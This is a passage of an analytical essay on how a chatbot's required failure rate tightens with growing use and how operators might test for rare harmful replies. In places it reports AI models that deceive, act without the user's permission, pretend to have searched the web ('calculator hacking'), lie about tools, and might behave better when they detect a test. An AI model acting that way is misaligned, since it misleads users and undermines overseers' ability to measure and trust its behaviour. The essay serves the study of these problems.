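People also change what they use a chatbot for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all use by July 2025. If suicide-related messages were a constant share of non-work messages and never appeared in work messages, s, their share of all messages, would have risen by about a third. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that assumption. OpenAI also found that people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up, so someone who joined for help with emails may later ask about a drug.

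New users can raise a chatbot's failure rate even if the model stays the same. Over half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English, and Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. In the earlier example, 2% of suicide-related messages were in languages that the model handles badly, where it fails 10% of the time instead of 0.8%. If that share grew to 4%, the overall failure rate would rise from 0.98% to 1.17%.

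### How capability can raise the harm from each failure

Published figures support the growth in use, but there are almost none for the growth in h. There are good reasons to expect h to rise as AI systems improve, but how much it rises in these examples is an assumption.

People are more likely to believe and act on a more accurate chatbot's answers, including its wrong ones. In the painkiller example, half of the people who read a wrong dose believed it, and a quarter of those took it. Suppose a more accurate chatbot persuades 80% of readers, and 40% of them act. Then h rises by a factor of 2.56, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 390. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol gives about 68% fewer responses with factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on complex financial, medical and legal questions, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. If wrong doses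 also fell by 68% but each became 2.56 times as likely to injure someone, injuries would fall by only 18%. A 20% increase in messages would then cancel nearly all of that improvement.

New permissions can suddenly make harmless exposures dangerous. OpenAI launched its dots agents in September 2026 and, Mediasat reports, has since let them sign in to websites and, for some American subscribers, pay for purchases. Before that change, none of dots' actions could buy the wrong thing, so no trend could have predicted the new share. Agents are also prone to mistakes with money. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service simulations, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model.

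Longer tasks give a mistake more time to spread. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a typical agent session can involve hundreds of actions that depend on or change files and services outside the conversation. If an agent misreads its instructions at the fifth action and carries on, a person who checks after 20 actions finds 15 more built on the mistake, while one who checks after 200 finds 195.

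Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy for a similar reason. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works alone. If a reviewer catches nine in ten mistakes, removing the reviewer makes h ten times as high, so the agent's failure rate must fall to a tenth of what was required before.

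Users may check a chatbot's answers less often when it is nearly always right. Suppose people check half of all answers and each check has a 90% chance of catching an error, so 55% of errors go uncaught. If they come to check only one answer in ten, 91% go uncaught and h rises by about two-thirds. Voice use may also reduce checking. IT之家 reports that 250 million people a week dictate to ChatGPT or talk with it. Those who only dictate still read the reply, but someone who hears a dose read aloud has no leaflet link to tap.

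### One more nine every 20 months

Suppose we start from the target for suicide-related messages and keep the limit at one serious incident a year, while exposures and harm probability each double every 12 months.

| Months from now | Suicide-related messages a day | h | Failures allowed a year | Required conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 730,000 |
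| 12 | 4 million | 1 in 500 | 500 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 24 | 8 million | 1 in 250 | 250 | 1 in 12 million |
| 36 | 16 million | 1 in 125 | 125 | 1 in 47 million |

The required failure rate falls to a quarter of its value each year, so it halves every six months. It falls tenfold, which adds another nine to the required reliability, every 6 × log₂(10) months, or about 20 months.

In general, if exposures double every d₁ months and h doubles every d₂ months, the required rate halves every 1 / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂) months. Weekly users grew by half in the year to autumn 2026, a doubling time of about 20 months. If exposures grew at that pace and h still doubled every year, the chatbot would need another nine every 25 months. If h stayed constant, it would need one every five and a half years. Whether h is rising therefore matters more than the exact growth in users. Lawsuits and a single laboratory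 trial cannot show a yearly trend, so the doubling of h in this example is only a plausible guess.

### Whether safety improves fast enough

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its safeguards had cut poor responses by 65% to 80% compared with the version of GPT-5 it released on August 15, an improvement that took about ten weeks. In the worked example, a 65% cut offsets about nine months of tightening, and an 80% cut offsets about 14. If OpenAI could repeat such a cut every nine months, it would at least keep up with the requirement.

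The improvement over a longer period is less encouraging. Clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide found 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5. GPT-4o was first released in May 2024, about 17 months before the updated GPT-5, and the example's required failure rate falls to a seventh of its starting value in that time. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times after its release and the test used hard cases instead of ordinary ones.

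A chatbot that starts far from its target must also improve faster than the target tightens. If it now mishandles 1% of suicide-related messages, its failure rate is 7,300 times too high. In five years the target will have tightened by a factor of about 1,000, so meeting it then would take about 15 successive 65% cuts in the failure rate, or one every four months.

Some failure rates have stayed roughly flat. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across four models in the GPT-5 series, and the rates of nine of them changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A flat rate will eventually exceed the maximum allowed rate, which in the worked example drops by 29% every three months.

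In one new type of failure, models starting with GPT-5.1 sometimes used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had done a search. In GPT-5.4 this happened in 35 of every 100,000 replies, about 20 times the rate OpenAI's method had forecast. At the reference chatbot's volume that would be 1.4 million replies a day, if its whole traffic behaved like the conversations in the study. The harm is small when the sum is right, but a new type of failure could just as easily be dangerous, and an operator can't account for a failure it hasn't listed.

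A more capable model can be worse at following instructions. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it departed from instructions too often and tended to deceive. It also pursued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this was risky. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, which is cheaper, almost as advanced, and responds better to instructions.

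Other evidence suggests that capability usually helps. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and each company's most capable models complied best. Greater capability could also lower h. A better chatbot might ask which other drugs the user takes before it suggests a dose, or recognise that someone has already taken too much and tell them to call an ambulance. If h halved every year while exposures doubled, the requirement would stay the same.

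Both effects are probably real, but in different products. For a chatbot that only gives advice, better judgement about the user's situation could outweigh the extra trust people place in it. For an agent that gains passwords and a means of payment, h is more likely to rise, because its mistakes can now empty an account rather than just produce bad text.

### A limit per user

The requirement tightens with volume only because T stays fixed, and T could reasonably grow. Suppose an operator accepts a yearly risk of τ per user instead of a fixed number of incidents. With U users who each send m messages a year, T is τ × U and N is m × U, so the number of users cancels:

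p = τ × U / (m × U × h) = τ / (m × h)

An operator that held serious incidents per user constant, accepting one a year at 800 million users, would accept 1.5 a year at 1.2 billion. Its required failure rate would tighten only if each person sent more messages or h rose. That rate can be much looser than the one required under a fixed annual total.

| Period | Growth in messages | Growth in weekly users | Cut in permitted rate, fixed total | Cut in permitted rate, per-user limit |
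|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Over 5 times | About 3.5 times | Over 80% | About 30% |
| December 2024 to July 2025 | 2.5 times | 2.3 times | 60% | 7% |
| October 2025 to autumn 2026 | Unknown; 1.5 times if use per person is constant | 1.5 times | 33% | 0% |

A per-user limit does not slow the tightening when existing users send more messages, and eDiscovery Today reports that even the earliest adopters increased their use. In the worked example, the chatbot would still need another nine every 20 months if all the growth in exposures came from existing users. If all the growth came from new users, the chatbot would need another nine every 40 months, because only the rise in h would tighten the requirement.

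Aviation supports the per-user approach. Its limit is one catastrophe per billion flight hours, so the number of permitted crashes rises with traffic, and passengers care about their own flight. A fixed total for each company would also tighten the reference chatbot's requirement if 100 million people switched to it from a rival and asked the same questions, even though the world would have no more risky conversations.

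The argument for a fixed total of permitted deaths is that every extra death is as bad as the last, however popular the product is. At one serious incident a year, the choice between a fixed total and a fixed risk per user hardly matters. But with a limit of 1 death per million users a year, growth from 800 million to 1.2 billion users would raise the permitted deaths from 800 to 1,200 a year without anyone having to justify the extra 400.

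A per-user limit is reasonable for harm to users themselves, as long as reaching a ceiling on the total requires a new decision. For example, an operator could let T grow with its users until it reaches two serious incidents a year, and then have to publicly justify any further increase. The limit for bystanders should not grow with users, because there are fewer non-users as the product spreads. A lifetime budget for catastrophe should not grow either, since having more users does not make a pandemic that kills a billion people more tolerable.

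Some people would also raise T as the benefits to each user grow. This is harder to do honestly, because the operator measures those benefits itself and is likely to report larger ones just when its failure rate is too high. An operator that wants to raise T this way should say in advance which benefit it will measure and how much extra harm a given increase would justify.

### When to recalculate

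The operator needs to redo the calculation for each release, because a new model can change h and attract new uses as well as change how often the service fails. Changes to the system prompt should count as releases too. For the typical kind of misbehaviour in Williams and colleagues' data, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although the largest changes came between models. If a release brings a new type of failure, the operator also has to allocate it a share of T, from the reserve if there is one.

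Operators should recalculate the target when volume has grown by a set amount, rather than on fixed dates. An operator can build in headroom by calculating the target for 25% more at-risk messages than it has now, which tightens 1 in 730,000 to about 1 in 910,000. The target then remains valid until at-risk messages have grown by 25%. That would take about ten weeks at the pace of September and October 2026, and about a year at the pace of the preceding months, so a yearly review would work at the slower pace but come far too late at the faster one. The operator should count at-risk messages rather than all messages, because their share, s, can rise while total use stays flat. Fixing a model takes time, so the work should start when about half of the headroom is gone.

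An operator has to calculate the required failure rate for a new permission before granting it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that forecasts from old conversations stay accurate after a step change in what a model can do. OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address, which would let a faulty agent write to people who never agreed to deal with one. An operator could first give such a permission to a few thousand users, require them to confirm every message, and count how often they refuse. The operator also has to recalculate when it offers an old permission to more people. In December 2026 OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan, which increased exposures without changing what a dot can do.

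If new evidence, such as a trial or a court case, suggests that h is higher than the operator assumed, the operator should tighten the target at once and check the evidence afterwards. If the evidence suggests that h is lower, the operator should wait for independent confirmation before loosening the target. The operator's own incident count is also evidence. If the true average is one serious incident a year, four or more in a year would happen by chance only about once in 50 years, so four should prompt the operator to check both h and its measured failure rate.

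Sometimes the recalculated target will be stricter than the system can meet, and the operator can then postpone the change that tightened it. In August 2026 OpenAI lifted the limit on text messages for free ChatGPT users and made GPT-5.6 Luna their default model. In OpenAI's own tests, Luna makes 62% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. If that reduction holds in ordinary use, free users could send 2.6 times as many messages before the number of errors returned to its old level. An operator without such an improvement could keep its message limit until it has one. Growth from new sign-ups is harder to postpone, because the operator would have to turn people away.

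## Judging whether a system meets its required rate

The simplest evidence that a system meets its recalculated target is a long run without failures, and a stricter target needs a longer run.

### The rule of three

If a system fails at rate p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, so an operator who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 / n. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies this rule to a sample of 100,000 conversations, in which a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

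The target for harmful replies about suicide was about 1 in 1.46 billion messages. Showing that a system meets it takes about 4.4 billion messages without a failure, slightly more than a day of the reference deployment's traffic. Developers are unlikely to run a test that large before release, so the evidence would have to come from real users.

The operator could shorten the test by looking only at suicide-related messages, where the target is 1 in 730,000. It would need about 2.2 million clean replies, and it could generate those before release by giving stored messages to the new model. But the test would cover only the messages that the operator's classifier recognised as being about suicide. Each failure also makes the test longer:

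| Failures found | Suicide-related replies needed to show the target is met |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 million |
| 1 | 3.5 million |
| 2 | 4.6 million |
| 5 | 7.7 million |

A chatbot that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of producing 2.2 million replies without a failure. The chance is still slightly below half if its failure rate is a quarter of the target, and it is 74% if the rate is a tenth of the target. An operator that wants to pass on the first try therefore needs a much safer chatbot than the target requires.

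Measuring a failure rate precisely takes more runs than showing that it is below a limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes 10 million runs. By the rule of three, 300,000 runs without a failure are enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

### When a clean record misleads

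The rule counts only detected failures. If a grader catches 80% of failures at random, the operator needs 2.7 million clean replies instead of 2.2 million. If the grader misses every failure of one type, such as replies that describe a method in slang, any number of clean replies would give no evidence about how often that type occurs. The operator can test the grader by mixing known failures into the replies it checks. If the grader flags all 300 of 300 known failures, its miss rate is probably below 1%, provided that the known failures resemble real ones.

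A false-alarm rate of one per 1,000 replies would produce about 2,200 false alarms in a test of 2.2 million, and people would have to read them all to make sure that none was a real failure. Clinicians don't always agree on such replies, so two panels could disagree about whether even one failure had occurred.

Trials that share a fault are not independent. The chatbot whose shared fault appears on one day in 1,000 handles 4 billion messages without a failure on each of the other days. Applying the rule of three to one of those days would put its failure rate below 1 in 1.3 billion, when the true average is 1 in a million. If updates cause the faults, the operator should count updates rather than messages as the trials. Showing that fewer than one update in 10 is faulty then takes 30 updates without a fault, or six years at five updates a year.

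Long conversations and agents also break the independence assumption, because an early mistake affects later steps. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes such uses for this reason. It measures reliability as the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure. If an operator initially considered every small failure rate equally likely, then after n messages without a failure, the chance that the next n will also have none is only about one half.

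### Replaying real conversations before release

Williams and colleagues developed Deployment Simulation to give OpenAI some of this evidence before release. They take people's conversations with the current model, cut each off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including unsafe help with self-harm. After release, the same grader checks real conversations, so the team can compare its forecasts with what happened.

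The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecast can be several times too low without lowering the correlation much.

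The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved its method and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team saw the results, so it could not have fitted the forecasts to them. It later corrected two errors in the rival forecasts it used for comparison, and both corrections made its own method look less impressive.

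Deployment Simulation beat forecasts based on difficult test prompts in six of the nine categories that allowed a comparison. Overall, it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. But it had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in either direction.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for misuse of the web browser as a calculator, which the team calls calculator hacking. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But an operator that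 had relied on the forecast would have accepted 21 times as many of these failures as it expected.

Replayed conversations are harder for a model to distinguish from real use than artificial tests are. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones. This matters because a model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass any number of artificial trials, and the rule of three would then bound only its failure rate in tests.

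The method cannot detect failures anywhere near as rare as the target for suicide-related replies, which is 7 in 10 billion. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the team calculated a detection threshold of about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000, which is about 40,000 times the target. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, and the team assumed that its audit would notice anything that appeared at least 10 times. Finding a new failure at the target rate would take about 29 billion conversations.

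### Repeating the test on public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. They gave about 100,000 of them to five OpenAI models and compared the resulting forecasts with rates from live use. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The test used new data, but it was not independent, because both researchers work at OpenAI and worked on the original study.

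The forecasts were least accurate for agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so the sample also contains few of the long conversations in which a chatbot's safeguards may weaken. A regulator could use such data to see which failures are common and to compare companies, but not to confirm that a chatbot fails less than once in a million messages.

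### Forecasting from near misses

Replaying a conversation once shows only whether the model failed that time. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour in response.

They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. The points often lie close to a straight line, as extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of queries.

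For example, suppose the worst of 100 test queries gets a dangerous answer once in 10^10 tries, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10^9. The exponent fell by a tenth, from 10 to 9, when the number of queries rose tenfold. If the line holds, it should fall by another tenth with each further tenfold increase, to 8.1 for 10,000 queries and about 7.3 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then get a dangerous answer about once in 20 million tries.

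The method was tested on AI-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes, the figure was 72%, and the forecast was too low about a third of the time. The method was also used to forecast the chance of at least one dangerous answer across many requests, which is closer to what an operator with a required rate needs. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when made from 1,000 requests.

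No forecast was tested for a deployment more than 1,000 times as large as the test. One day of the reference chatbot's traffic is more than a million times as large as a 1,000-query test. Suppose that the exponent in the example really falls by 15%, not 10%, with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast would then be about six times too low for 100,000 queries, which still counts as a success by the factor-of-ten standard, but about 26 times too low for 4 billion.

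Larger deployments can also include kinds of queries that were missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 prompts. If the most dangerous queries are too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the milder ones, and a better way of drawing it would not help.

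Their solution is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. The training needs a safeguard, because without one the forecasts improved partly because the model got worse, and the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They trained models much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is unknown whether the method would work on a product like the reference chatbot.

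### Looking where failures are likely

Testers can also find rare failures faster through importance sampling, which means oversampling the inputs that cause them and then reweighting the results, as with the Burmese replies earlier. If hard messages make up 1 in 1,000 of real traffic but half of a test, each failure on a hard message counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Kim and colleagues applied this method to school mathematics problems with changeable names and numbers. Failures were concentrated on a few inputs. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the mistakes by a small OpenAI model occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Learning which values caused trouble and testing them more often reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. The same saving would reduce the 2.2 million suicide-related replies needed for testing to about 14,000. But a mathematics problem has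 a known answer and a limited set of variations, and nobody can list all the ways a distressed person might write to a chatbot.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a model's replies. The method alters a model's internal calculations to make it more willing to cause harm, collects its replies, and gives less weight to those the original model would rarely write. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies per request, a tenth to a twentieth of the usual number. The paper's other results show why such methods are needed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it replied once to each, but answered 74% at least once when it replied 10,000 times to each.

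These estimates could replace the compute-heavy repeated sampling in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests this use for its own method. The estimates still depend on having the right requests. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

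A method can also measure a very low probability that doesn't describe real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model writes absurdly long or repetitive answers. The method finds, for example, the worst tenth of prompts, then the worst tenth of prompts similar to those, and so on, reaching one in a million after six steps. The prompts come from a random procedure instead of from users, and the researchers warn against reading their results as rates in actual use. To check a target this way, an operator would first need a similar procedure that generates realistic messages.

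### The limits of testing

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before chatbots. Demonstrating that aircraft meet aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 34 years with 10,000 aircraft flying day and night. In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not establish such rates. They also argued that models that predict future reliability from past bug fixes still require too much testing. Running several separately written versions of a program helps only if the versions fail independently, which they argued experiments cannot establish at such low rates.

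Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that engineers might sometimes build software that meets an extreme requirement without being able to show that it does. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered a sound demonstration impossible before the software was in use. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

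Design arguments can help when testing can't show that a failure rate is low enough. Suppose that a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose once in 10,000 answers, and that a simple program blocks any dose that doesn't match a reference table. If engineers are 99% sure that the program has no errors, and their remaining doubt is unrelated to which answers the model gets wrong, the chance of a wrong dose getting through is at most one in a million. They can reach this estimate without testing a million answers. The 99% is a judgement, though, and no comparably simple program could decide whether a reply to a suicidal person is safe.

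Evidence from earlier versions can also shorten a test. Suppose an operator is 90% sure from past releases that a new model meets the target for suicide-related replies, and believes that a model that misses the target would fail 100 times as often as allowed. About 22,000 replies without a failure would then reduce the chance that the new model misses the target from 10% to 0.6%. The rule of three requires about 100 times as many replies. But if a bad model would fail only twice as often as allowed, the same test would leave the chance at nearly 10%. The test is shorter because the operator assumes that bad models fail far more often than allowed, which it should be able to support with records of its earlier releases.

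### Met, not met or not demonstrable

An operator can compare its target failure rate with the range of rates that are plausible given the evidence. If the target lies inside that range, the operator should keep testing as long as a test it can afford could show whether the system meets the target.

| Verdict | Evidence | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The whole plausible range is below the target | Release or continue, keep sampling real use, and test again after every update |
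| Not met | The whole plausible range is above the target | Hold the release or restrict the risky use, close the gap, and publish the measured rate |
| Not demonstrable, limited harm | No affordable test could settle it, but each failure harms few people | Release in stages, count incidents, and agree in advance on the count that stops the release |
| Not demonstrable, catastrophic harm | No affordable test could settle it, and one failure could be irreversible | Withhold the capability unless limits on access and design make the harm unlikely even when the model fails |

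The invoice agent is allowed at most one error per 667 payments, so 2,000 payments in a row without an error would show that it meets the target. The agent makes 20,000 payments a year, so the test would take only about five weeks, during which a person would approve each payment.

#### The self-harm target

The nearest published figures for the suicide example come from Williams and colleagues. They forecast that GPT-5.4 would give unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 5.5 of every 100,000 replies, and measured 3.7 in live use. The measured rate is about 54,000 times the target of 1 in 1.46 billion. If all the unsafe replies were to the 0.05% of messages about suicide, the chatbot would be mishandling about 7% of those messages, well above the 1% in the earlier examples.

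Chance cannot explain the gap, because 3.7 per 100,000 in 700,000 conversations is about 26 replies, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. False alarms by the grader could explain part of it, since one in every 50,000 replies would account for more than half of the cases. The category may also include milder failures than those in the worked example, and the figure covers only certain ChatGPT users and excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files.

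Even so, the verdict for GPT-5.4 is "not met". Its measured rate is more than five times the loosest target in the earlier table, which allows 100 serious incidents a year and is based on the assumption that only 1 failure in 100,000 causes one. GPT-5.4 would meet that target only if more than four in five of the flagged replies were false alarms.

At the reference volume, the measured rate amounts to 54 million failures a year. If 1 in 1,000 caused a death or serious injury, there would be 54,000 such incidents a year, far more than lawsuits or news reports have recorded. Either most of the harm goes unrecorded or the flagged replies are much less dangerous than we assumed in the example. Clinicians could start to find out which by reading a sample of 1,000 flagged replies. The operator should do this next because it would improve the estimates of both the failure rate and h. Meanwhile,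 it should strengthen its safeguards.

#### The catastrophic target

The limit for helping with a biological attack was 1.7 successes per million serious attempts, or about 1 in 600,000. This is close to the limit of 1 in 730,000 for suicide-related replies, but attack attempts are much rarer. The reference chatbot receives 2 million suicide-related messages a day, while the example assumed 1,000 serious attempts at an attack a year. Showing that the system meets the limit would take 1.8 million attempts without a success, or about 1,800 years at that rate. Hired testers couldn't make enough attempts, because each realistic one takes weeks. Some real attackers would also hide their successes.

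The evidence can still show that a model fails the target. If testers made 1,000 realistic attempts and one succeeded, the operator could be 95% confident that the true rate was above 1 in 20,000, or about 30 times the limit. If none succeeded, the results would show only that the rate was below 3 in 1,000, a bound nearly 1,800 times the limit. For loss of control, there is no agreed unit to count as an attempt.

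A model that has passed every test therefore gets the verdict "not demonstrable", and its developer should act as the last row of the table requires. The developer could remove dangerous biological knowledge from the model, give the full version only to vetted laboratories, and keep the model on its own servers so that the developer can withdraw it. It can measure how often each safeguard fails on its own, but not whether one skilled attacker would defeat them all. If the developer releases the model more widely anyway, it should state who judged the risk acceptable and on what grounds, and should not describe a clean test record as proof that the model meets the limit.
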